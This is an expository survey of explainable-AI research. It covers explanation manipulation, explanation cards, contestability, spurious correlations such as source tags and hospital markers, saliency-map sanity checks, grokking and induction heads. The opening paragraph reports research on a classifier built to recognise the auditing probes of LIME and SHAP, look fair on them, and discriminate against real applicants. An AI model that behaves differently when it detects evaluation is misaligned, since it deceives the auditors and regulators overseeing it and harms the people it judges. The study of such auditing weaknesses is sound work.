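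Günther and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where two attributes always vary together. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated a more deceptive trick. Their model was built to detect the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate and give unbiased results for them, while still discriminating among real people. The following year they showed that counterfactuals can be manipulated too. Günther and colleagues also cite a proof that outsiders have difficulty detecting such manipulation afterwards from the explanations alone.

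A regulator who suspects discrimination would therefore do better to compare how the lender treats citizens and foreigners, because that comparison shows the same gap before and after the change. Sovrano and colleagues rate SHAP highly, but a high rating does not protect against a provider that designs its model to mislead.

### Explanation cards

Honest lenders can give applicants more than the output of an explanation method. In practice, people make plans based on explanations. A refused applicant who learns that an income of 40,000 would have been enough might find a new job that pays that much and apply again. But the new job resets the time in the job to zero, so the score is 400 and the lender refuses again. With no time in the job, the applicant would have needed 45,000.

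*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that the provider should state which conclusions an explanation supports and which it doesn't. People who receive a counterfactual tend to assume that exceeding the target will also be enough, that the advice will still hold if their circumstances change slightly, and that similar applicants would get similar advice. The provider has access to the model, so it can check each assumption and report the result on a card.

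Their sample card uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. Its advice to an applicant without savings is to open an account and save 100 marks. This advice stays valid for any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or a different number of dependants might. People under 26.5 with similar finances get the same advice. A card for the loan rule could be shorter: "An income of 40,000 or more is enough if you have been in your job for at least two years and have no more than one missed payment. If you change jobs, you will need 45,000."

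One proposed explanation for doctors is a card based on SHAP. For an attribute such as age, the card plots the Shapley values among the 50 most similar patients and shows how much the prediction changes when only age changes. In one example, the Shapley values rise with age while the predicted risk falls, because the Shapley values of the other attributes also depend on age. A wide band on the card means the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of getting older.

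The guarantees make the explanations informative in the mathematical sense, however small the range they cover, although SHAP values must also vary little enough within that range. For a complicated model, the range may be too small to be useful, but the applicant can at least see this on the card. Günther and colleagues support their proposal with proofs and examples, which don't establish whether applicants understand the cards. The guarantee also covers only the current model. If the lender retrains it or raises the pass mark while the applicant is saving, the advice can fail unless the lender has promised to honour it for a certain period.

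### Changing the decision or overturning it

An accurate explanation can still be of little help to the person who receives it. People who want a different decision can seek *recourse*, which means changing their circumstances so that the next decision goes their way, for example by earning more. They can also rely on *contestability*, the ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. Huang and Grote describe recourse as concerned with a future decision and contestability with a past one. Someone who seeks recourse by spending four years building up a longer job history accepts the original refusal. A person whose file contains a stranger's missed payment has grounds to dispute the refusal and should not have to wait four years.

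Explanation methods mostly serve recourse. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, Freiesleben and colleagues test whether they can also serve contestability. They judge decisions by the lender's own standards, not by an ideal of fairness. By those standards, a refusal is wrong if the applicant would have repaid the loan, or if the applicant's true chance of repaying, given their attributes, was above the lender's threshold and the model underestimated it.

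Researchers have usually argued that explanations help people contest decisions by revealing something that conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example by training a decision tree on 1,000 German loans. The tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. In LIME's explanation, too, asking for more money improved this applicant's chances.

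The applicant still cannot show that the refusal was the mistake. If people who borrow 1,344 and 1,382 should get the same answer, one of the two answers is wrong, but it might be the approval. The conflict proves only that the model makes an error somewhere near this case, which is true of most models. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, which looks for short rules. They also assume the best case for the applicant, in which the common-sense rule is correct, but often it isn't. A pass mark always separates some people who are nearly identical, such as those who score 419 and 420, and a lender has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently.

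The tree in the example was unusually bad. The researchers let it grow without limit, and it classified 68% of new cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct about 70% of the time. But their argument also holds for good models.

It may be too strict for a first complaint, though. People can use their European right to human intervention without first proving an error. A loan officer has good reason to review a refusal after learning that the applicant would have been approved if they had asked for 38 marks more. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that nearby errors can be a starting point.

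### Three kinds of evidence that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues think applicants should get access to better evidence, and describe three kinds.

*Incorrect attribute values* are the simplest case. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, the correct score is 440, and the lender has no grounds to refuse under its own rule. To discover this, applicants need to see the data the lender used and test corrected values on the model.

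*Overruling evidence* is relevant information that the model never received. If a professor accuses a student of cheating, the student can produce earlier drafts of the essay. A loan applicant could show that a bank's technical fault caused a missed payment. The applicant has to explain the new fact because the lender has no model that includes it, and someone has to judge how much it matters. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation, which probably favours articulate applicants.

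*Predictive multiplicity* means that equally good models disagree about the person. Developers make many arbitrary choices during training, such as which random numbers to start from. Suppose a lender trains 100 versions of its model that differ only in such choices, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 versions are wrong, so a version picked at random had at least a 30% chance of getting this case wrong. This seems a strong argument for human review, but a weaker one for reversing the decision, because most versions still refuse and we can't tell from the split which decision is correct. The argument is strongest when the versions split almost evenly, because the outcome then depends on little more than chance.

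In their reading, the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view covers overruling evidence, and Recital 71 calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The case for data and corrections is much stronger than the case for multiplicity, which would require companies to train many extra models. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge the cost and the risk to trade secrets, but say that a lender that cannot support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

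Huang and Grote come to similar conclusions about counterfactuals. They acknowledge that counterfactuals take little computation and work with any model, and that psychologists find people learn to reason about how things could have gone differently between the ages of about five and twelve. But they also find that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, and that some of the information people need is too complex for a counterfactual or lies outside the model. For example, no change to the inputs will reveal that a model predicts the wrong thing, as when developers use patients' health costs to measure how ill they are.

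They therefore propose letting people choose a limited number of counterfactuals. The refused applicant, who knows which facts are doubtful, could enter zero missed payments and see that the loan would have been approved. A program that searches for the smallest change has no information about which fact is in dispute. The limit matters to lenders because someone could reconstruct the loan rule from a few exact scores. The system could return only "approved" or "refused", which would reveal less about the rule and still answer this applicant's question.

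### Reasons that a lawyer would accept

Górski doubts that better software can solve the problem. A statement such as "your age contributed 40% to the rejection" describes what happened in the model, but doesn't explain why a lender is allowed to consider age or what the borrower can do about the rejection. Górski thinks such explanations risk creating a regulatory fiction, in which lenders formally comply but borrowers gain nothing. Philosophers of science distinguish between how someone arrived at an idea and the arguments that support it. Górski applies this distinction to lending, and argues that borrowers mainly need to know what justifies the decision.

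A justification can give the borrower more to dispute. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate. If a lender had to argue that age meets this standard, the borrower could dispute that argument directly. Górski's proposal would keep the technical explanation and add a legal justification, which partly addresses the worry that a lender could cite good reasons that played no part in the score. The lender would have to connect its justification to the model's actual behaviour, so the technical explanation must still be faithful.

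Legal scholars have also found computed explanations hard to understand and incomplete. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports a study in which they looked at several kinds of explanation, answered a questionnaire and then gave interviews. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The scholars judged the explanations largely by whether they would help people exercise their rights, which is close to the reasoning of the EU's highest court. However, the study is evidence only about legal experts' opinions, not about what borrowers understand.

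Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) compared properties of explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law. In the title of their 2026 review of legal and technical work, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber call the problem the "law-XAI translation gap".

### What developers write when told to explain

Someone also has to turn the output of SHAP or LIME into words. Sovrano and colleagues left this step out of their ratings because it varies between cultures, sectors and organisations, and because laws seldom prescribe how to do it. In many companies, the developers do it.

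Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested how well developers explain AI systems. Their 194 participants were taking a graduate course on building machine learning systems. Most had some experience, including 29% who had worked in industry as data scientists or software engineers. After several hours of teaching on explanation methods, participants spent about eight hours on an assignment about a device that nurses or volunteers would use to check people with diabetes for eye damage. They had to explain both the device in general and individual results.

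In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of 124 participants one of six versions of a policy to follow, but their grades did not depend on following it. The policy was either one sentence long or came with a detailed list of requirements. It either stated no purpose or said it was meant to preserve people's dignity or to help people work with the AI. In the second experiment, a semester later, 70 participants all received the detailed version, and their grades depended on following it. The assignment also specified that the general explanation was for nurses and the individual one for patients.

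The wording of the policy made almost no difference. Participants largely wrote about what they already understood, such as the model's accuracy, and often ignored the rest. In the first experiment, 98% of the individual explanations highlighted parts of the eye image with a tool such as Anchors or LIME, but participants often didn't say what the highlighting meant. One participant printed the Shapley values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

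Grading improved compliance with most of the requirements, but not always by much. Even in the second experiment, only 20% reported what personal data the system used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. The explanations themselves hardly got better:

| Problem, as judged by the researchers | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Readers would need to know about machine learning | 88% |
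| Ignored the setting in which people would use the device | 66% |
| Patients would need medical knowledge (individual explanations only) | 22% |
| Even experts could not make sense of it | 7% of individual and 12% of general explanations |

The policy also required explanations for untrained readers to be at an eighth-grade reading level. Only four explanations met this requirement, and no participant met it in both tasks. The researchers used a formula that penalises long words, so the test was rather harsh on explanations that needed terms such as "diabetic retinopathy". But participants also complained about the requirement, and one argued that software experts don't usually need "perfect English".

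Ignoring the setting was the only problem that clearly became less common in the second experiment, especially in the general explanations. Nahar and colleagues attribute this to the grading, which made participants think beyond the model by requiring them to address things like harm and misuse. Naming the readers in advance may also have helped.

The study has limits. The researchers interviewed patients and medical professionals beforehand, but they judged the explanations themselves instead of showing them to nurses and patients. The students also knew less about medicine than a company that makes medical devices would, and they had nobody to ask. But they had just been taught about explanation, and many working developers have not been. The results are probably a fair guide to what happens when a company gives the job to an engineer without further help.

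A rule that only requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation, as Article 86 of the AI Act does, may therefore lead developers to produce many charts that few people can use. Nahar and colleagues recommend that policymakers suggest concrete methods, such as interviewing users and testing explanations on them, and say what counts as evidence of compliance. Developers would also need training. American credit law gives developers less discretion because it sets out how to choose reasons.

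The clinical professionals the researchers consulted wanted patients to receive less information than even the best participants provided. They would include the result, the personal data used, what to do next, and whom to contact with questions or doubts. A refusal letter like this would give the score and the pass mark, list the income, job history and missed payments on file, and explain how to correct them. The applicant could spot the stranger's missed payment in that list without LIME or SHAP. A lender using a large neural network would still have to compute which attributes to name as the main reasons, and check that those were the true reasons.

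## Attributes: what a model has learned to rely on

A refused applicant cares about one decision, but the developer who built the model has to answer for all of its decisions, including future ones about people unlike anyone in the records. Developers use many of the same explanation methods, but they can check the results by changing the inputs and running the model again.

Developers look for *spurious attributes*, which predict the answer in the training data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. Suppose the lender pools records from two branches. The manager of the northern branch knows most of the local customers and talks doubtful ones out of applying, so 95% of northern borrowers repaid, compared with 80% of southern ones. A network that receives the branch as an attribute will give northern applicants higher scores. If the lender then moves all applications online, the manager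 will no longer screen anyone, but the network will still give northern applicants higher scores.

A test on records kept out of training would not have revealed the problem. Those records come from the same two branches in the same years, so the branch predicts repayment there too. A network that uses the branch will do better on the test than one that ignores it.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case is a pneumonia network that rated asthma patients as safer than average, a fault that researchers found through another model rather than by examining the network. The network came from an American project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, recounts that another method in the project learned if-then rules, including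 one that asthma lowers the risk of death. The team inferred that the network, trained on the same data, had surely learned this pattern too.

The network was their most accurate model. The AUC, a common measure for such predictions, is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On one of the project's data sets, the network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

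The team could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they set the network aside because they didn't know what else was wrong with it. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also got intensive treatment and survived more often, in which case the network might have recommended sending them home. The project instead used a logistic regression model, which had learned the same thing about asthma, but the developers could change its asthma parameter by hand.

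Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 attributes. They used a *generalised additive model*, which replaces each parameter of a weighted sum with a curve. In the loan rule, a curve might add many points for each extra thousand of income up to 30 thousand, and few after that. They also added ten terms for pairs of attributes. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, a gain about as large as the old network's on the same data. People could still look at a graph of every term.

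The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and a developer could delete or redraw it. But the graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too got earlier or more aggressive care. A talk about this work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports the same pattern for heart disease. The speaker believed that the 1990s network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but nobody knew at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about them. The readable model showed why the team's caution was justified.

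As London argued, such patterns are faults only for some uses of a model. In slides for a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. He also points out that predicting these patterns raises the model's accuracy on the test set, so a developer who repairs the model should expect its test accuracy to fall.

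### The horse classifier and the source tag

Developers use *saliency maps* for photographs, because the attributes are pixels and a curve for each one is little help. A saliency map draws feature attributions as a picture, with the pixels that mattered most in the brightest colours. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made the maps in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from the model's output, dividing each unit's share of the output among the units that fed into it, until every pixel has a share.

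One study compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both were good at finding horses. The network scored 81.6% on the usual measure and the older classifier 80.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the network's saliency maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the collection for nearly a decade without noticing.

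Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse. These edits tested the classifier but did not repair it, which would take a further step such as removing the tags from the training pictures and training again.

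The network probably avoided relying on the tag because it had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. But it had learned to treat padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Its input had to be square, so the researchers had padded the edges of the pictures, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue from the sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's answers. The researchers had missed this fault when they looked through saliency maps by hand, and found it only after a program sorted the maps into groups.

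### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%), so about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH. A program that rated images only by where they came from, with Mount Sinai as the higher risk, would get an AUC of 0.861.

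Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Saliency maps showed that it used a metal token technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

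Another network identified which Mount Sinai department had taken each image, without error. The researchers inspected the images by hand and found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored one kind of image with its colours inverted. Pneumonia rates also differed between the departments, so even a model built for a single hospital could rely on the scanner to predict pneumonia.

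These maps explained the networks that recognised hospitals but did not show what the pneumonia network used. To find that out, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of training images with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each hospital, and trained a network on each set.

| Pneumonia rate in training images (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on new images from both | AUC on images from Indiana |
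|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Balancing the rates removed the advantage of recognising the hospital, and the network then performed about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. A developer who saw only the middle column would have rejected the balanced network as the worst of the five. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the drop from the middle column to the last was statistically significant for all four unbalanced networks.

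The problem returned in a more extreme form in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers often took images of infected patients from one source and images of everyone else from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model. Its positive images were 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and its negative images came from the NIH. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left-right markers, image edges, and arrows drawn on the images.

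DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. Adding the marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, while swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models did no better, and neither did one trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original ones. The researchers recommended collecting and processing all images in the same way. They also warned that testing at another hospital is not always enough, because some spurious attributes carry over. In both collections, for example, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images.

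### Does a saliency map depend on the model?

In these cases the saliency maps provided useful clues, which the researchers checked by editing images. Developers who skip that check need other evidence that a map shows what the model relies on. Many maps look convincing because they trace the outline of an object, but a simple edge detector can do that without using the model.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed testing a saliency map by replacing the trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the first layer, and redrawing the map at each stage. Randomising the parameters destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot have been showing it.

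The loan rule shows how two methods respond when the parameters change. The gradient measures how much the output changes when each attribute changes slightly. For the loan rule, it gives the parameters themselves, 4, 10 and −60. If we replace these with random numbers, say 5, −8 and 7, the explanation changes completely. A second method multiplies the gradient by the applicant's attributes, 30, 2 and 1. It gives 120, 20 and −60 for the real rule and 150, −16 and 7 for the random one. Income ranks highest both times, mostly because 30 is larger than 2 or 1. Pictures have the same problem. Black background pixels have the value zero, so the second method gives them zero whatever the parameters are, and the outline of the object stays visible in the explanation.

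The gradient passed the test, and so did Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions using one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative values while working backwards through the network, failed because its maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave a mixed result. The signs of the values became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but the bird in one picture remained recognisable, so a person looking at the map might not notice anything wrong.

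In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Some methods still produced plausible maps. If the map of a medical scan looks the same when the network has been trained on shuffled diagnoses, the map does not show how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Researchers still use the randomisation check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier that processes pictures in small patches. Randomising the model's parameters changed the maps a lot, and the paper takes this as a sign that the maps highlight what the model really sees. But passing the check shows only that the maps depend on the parameters somehow. A method that used the parameters only to seed a random pattern would also produce a different map after randomisation, so it would pass without explaining anything. Failing the check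 is still a good reason to reject a method.

### Planting faults on purpose

A stricter test is to build a model with a known fault and see whether an explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tried this with four kinds of fault:

- *A spurious background.* They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then sorted empty pictures of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The feature attributions did highlight them.
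- *Wrong labels.* They swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. The maps for these pictures looked much like maps from a network trained with the correct labels, so they were little help in finding the mistakes.
- *Lost parameters.* They randomised part of a trained network, as a software bug might. Guided backpropagation and several related methods again failed to react to changes in the upper layers. These included some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse maps. The horse result is still sound, because editing the pictures confirmed it.
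- *Unfamiliar pictures.* They gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other things. Some of the maps looked similar to those from a network trained on clothes, though the ranking of the pixels was quite different.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed identification program. Participants saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the program for sale. For most of the faults, they firmly rejected the program, but mainly because they could see that the breed names were wrong. When the program relied on backgrounds, most people noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but the median rating was still 2 or 3, depending on the method, and some people recommended the program.

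These participants could at least see the fault if they looked at the maps. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens when developers don't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. In some of the training data, they planted a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in every picture of one category. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that category.

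When pictures contained the tag or the stripes, the maps for faulty networks usually highlighted the signal. The blur was much harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. Maps of pictures without the signal didn't clearly show that a network was faulty. For the tag, three of the four methods produced rather different maps for sound and faulty networks. But a developer who has only the faulty network can't make this comparison, and the differences don't identify the tag as the cause when it isn't in the picture.

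The maps also raised false alarms, often highlighting a tag that the researchers had added to pictures although the network ignored tags. A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on the tag, even for a developer who already suspects that it does.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale. They told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw saliency maps, some saw scores for how much certain *concepts*, such as stripes, affected the output, and some saw the training pictures that had most influenced the result. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings for the faulty classifier.

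| What participants saw | Not told about spurious signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |

People who saw an explanation were warier of the faulty classifier than those who saw only predictions, but a rating of 3 does not amount to rejecting it. Only people who knew about possible signals and also saw concept scores tended to reject it. Developers have to choose which concept to score beforehand, so they must already suspect it.

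The experiments covered only images. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite similar work by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues, who found that the usefulness of feature attributions depended on the task, the kind of spurious signal and the data set.

### Data scientists and their tools

*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, found that data scientists tended to trust interpretability tools too much, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. The researchers watched 11 data scientists use two such tools and surveyed another 197 to see whether the tools helped people find common problems with data and models. One tool was the SHAP software for Shapley values, and the other was a version of the generalised additive model from the pneumonia study.

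Caruana co-wrote the study, so the criticism partly concerns his own kind of model. A graph of every term lets a developer find the asthma problem, but only if they read the graph correctly and ask why asthma would protect anyone. The pneumonia team could draw on doctors' knowledge, but a data scientist in an unfamiliar field may take a neat curve as confirmation that the model is sensible.

A later study, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), measured the effect of having such tools by asking 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a data set and a model. Those with access to interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate. The researchers attribute this to *bounded rationality*, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. On that account,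 people stop looking once a chart gives them such an answer. The tools may still help someone who keeps looking, but the result should worry a company that buys them to save its developers time.

### Finding a fault nobody suspects

The founding cases and the controlled tests seem to conflict on how useful explanations are, but much of the conflict disappears if we separate confirming a suspected fault from discovering an unsuspected one. A developer who suspects that a model relies on the source tag can paste the tag onto a hundred pictures of cars and count how many the model classifies as horses. This is a better test than any saliency map, and it needs no explanation method. Explanations would be most valuable for discovering unsuspected faults, but they performed worst at this in the controlled tests.

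Choosing which cases to look at is part of the difficulty. A developer who examines ten horse pictures at random has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag if a fifth of the pictures have one, but only about a 10% chance if one in a hundred does. The developer must then recognise the highlighted patch as a problem, which is easy when it is a tag in a corner but hard when it is a blurred background.

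The program that found the aeroplane padding makes the first step easier. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed saliency maps for a whole category of pictures and had the program group similar maps together. For horses it found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. A person then only has to look at a few groups instead of hundreds of maps. But the program can only group what the maps show, so errors in the maps carry over to the groups. Someone also still has to decide which groups are a problem.

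*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) tests what a model relies on by hiding objects in photographs instead of using saliency maps. The photographs come from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects. For every pair of object types, a program hides one and checks how often the model changes its answer about the other, then lists the pairs with the strongest effects. When it hid the people in pictures of tennis rackets, the model changed its answer about the racket 63% of the time. In one of these pictures, the saliency map would have suggested that the person didn't matter, but the model missed the racket once the person was hidden.

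The model found 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without them. Plumb and colleagues added edited pictures to the training data so that rackets and people were no longer correlated, then retrained the model. Across the patterns they treated this way, the retrained models relied less on the spurious object and performed better on data where that object didn't help.

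This comes closer to discovery, because nobody has to suspect the link between people and rackets beforehand. A developer could do something similar with the loan network by changing each attribute in turn, including the branch, and listing the ones that affect the most decisions. However, the search can only find attributes that are on its list. COCO's outlines cover people and rackets but not source tags, padding or scanner settings, and a lender's attributes might not include the branch manager who turned people away.

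## Training dynamics: what is learned, when, and from which examples

A developer who finds that the loan network relies on the borrower's branch may also want to know when it began to do so, and which training records led it to. The developer can't answer either question by testing the finished model. Similar questions apply to the loan rule, such as which past borrowers pushed its penalty for a missed payment up to 60 points. Researchers address these questions by studying *training dynamics*, the way a model's parameters and abilities change during training. They mostly compare *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved at different moments.

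### What the loss curve hides

Most developers follow training through a single number, the *loss*, which is the average error over the examples:

L(w) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(zᵢ, w)

Here w stands for all the parameters and ℓ(zᵢ, w) for the error on example i. A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and its error is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token.

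Suppose one borrower in 50 is self-employed, and within a few training steps the network's average loss on these borrowers falls from 2 to 0.5. The overall loss falls by only 1.5 / 50 = 0.03, which is easy to miss on a curve that is already falling. If the same steps raised the average loss on another group of the same size by 1.5, the two changes would cancel out in the overall loss.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes one theory of why loss curves look smooth. Models may learn many separate skills abruptly, but some skills are needed far more often in the data than others, so the total error still declines gradually.

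Some apparent jumps come from how people score a model. A ten-digit sum counts as correct only if all ten digits are right, so if a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 80% to 95%, its accuracy on whole sums jumps from 11% to 60%. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported jumps, but not all, because researchers have also found sharp changes in measures that give partial credit.

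### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found an extreme example in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They trained a small network on half of the division table modulo 97. It got almost all of those examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of learning the other half until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to master it. A developer who stopped at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Power and colleagues called the late improvement *grokking*. On a related task, when the training data covered only 25–30% of the table, each percentage point of the table they removed made the wait 40–50% longer.

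Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens between memorizing the training examples and generalizing to new ones in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small network of the type used in chatbots, to add modulo 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized these, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until roughly 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to almost 100%.

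They then examined the finished network's parameters and found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine.
2. It adds the angles for a and b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). For the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest possible.
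4. It adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single frequency would leave little margin for error. For 55 + 71, frequency 14 gives the right answer, 13, a score of 1 and a wrong answer, 14, a score of 0.71. The other four frequencies give the answer 14 scores of −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the wrong one about −2.

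To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the network's output except the waves at these five frequencies. The loss fell by 70%, so the removed parts had been slightly harmful. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. These results are unusually good evidence that the explanation is faithful to this network, but the explanation doesn't apply to every network that learns to add. *Clustering and Alignment* reports that transformers can also learn a second method. Researchers call it "Pizza" and the method described here "Clock".

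Knowing the final algorithm, the researchers could go back through the checkpoints and look for it. They split the output into K, the part at the five key frequencies, and R, the rest, and defined two measures:

- restricted loss = the error when K alone produces the answers
- excluded loss = the error on the training pairs when R alone produces the answers

Restricted loss and excluded loss both keep a constant term. Restricted loss falls as the circular method starts to work, while excluded loss rises as the network stops relying on memory, even for pairs it has memorised.

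| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Suddenly falls |

The circular method therefore formed gradually over thousands of epochs while accuracy hardly changed. Nanda and colleagues attribute the final jump to *weight decay*, a common training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The circular method works with smaller parameters than a memorised table, so weight decay removed the table once the circular method had formed.

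Weight decay can't be the cause of grokking in every case, because Power and colleagues did not use it in their million-step example. But Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other restraint on the parameters. Their measures also could not have predicted grokking, because nobody knew which five frequencies to track until training ended.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to large models. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking with images, text and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. But Barez and colleagues note that language models train on far more data than the networks in grokking experiments and repeat it far fewer times, and that no study has shown that the figures from those experiments apply to language models. Nanda and colleagues found no delay in their own networks when they supplied enough data.

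### Induction heads

Language models also change abruptly during training, and in small models researchers have traced the change to the formation of *induction heads*. These are a type of *attention head*, a transformer component that copies information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" appears earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". An induction head normally depends on another head in an earlier layer that records which token came before each token, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to form one.

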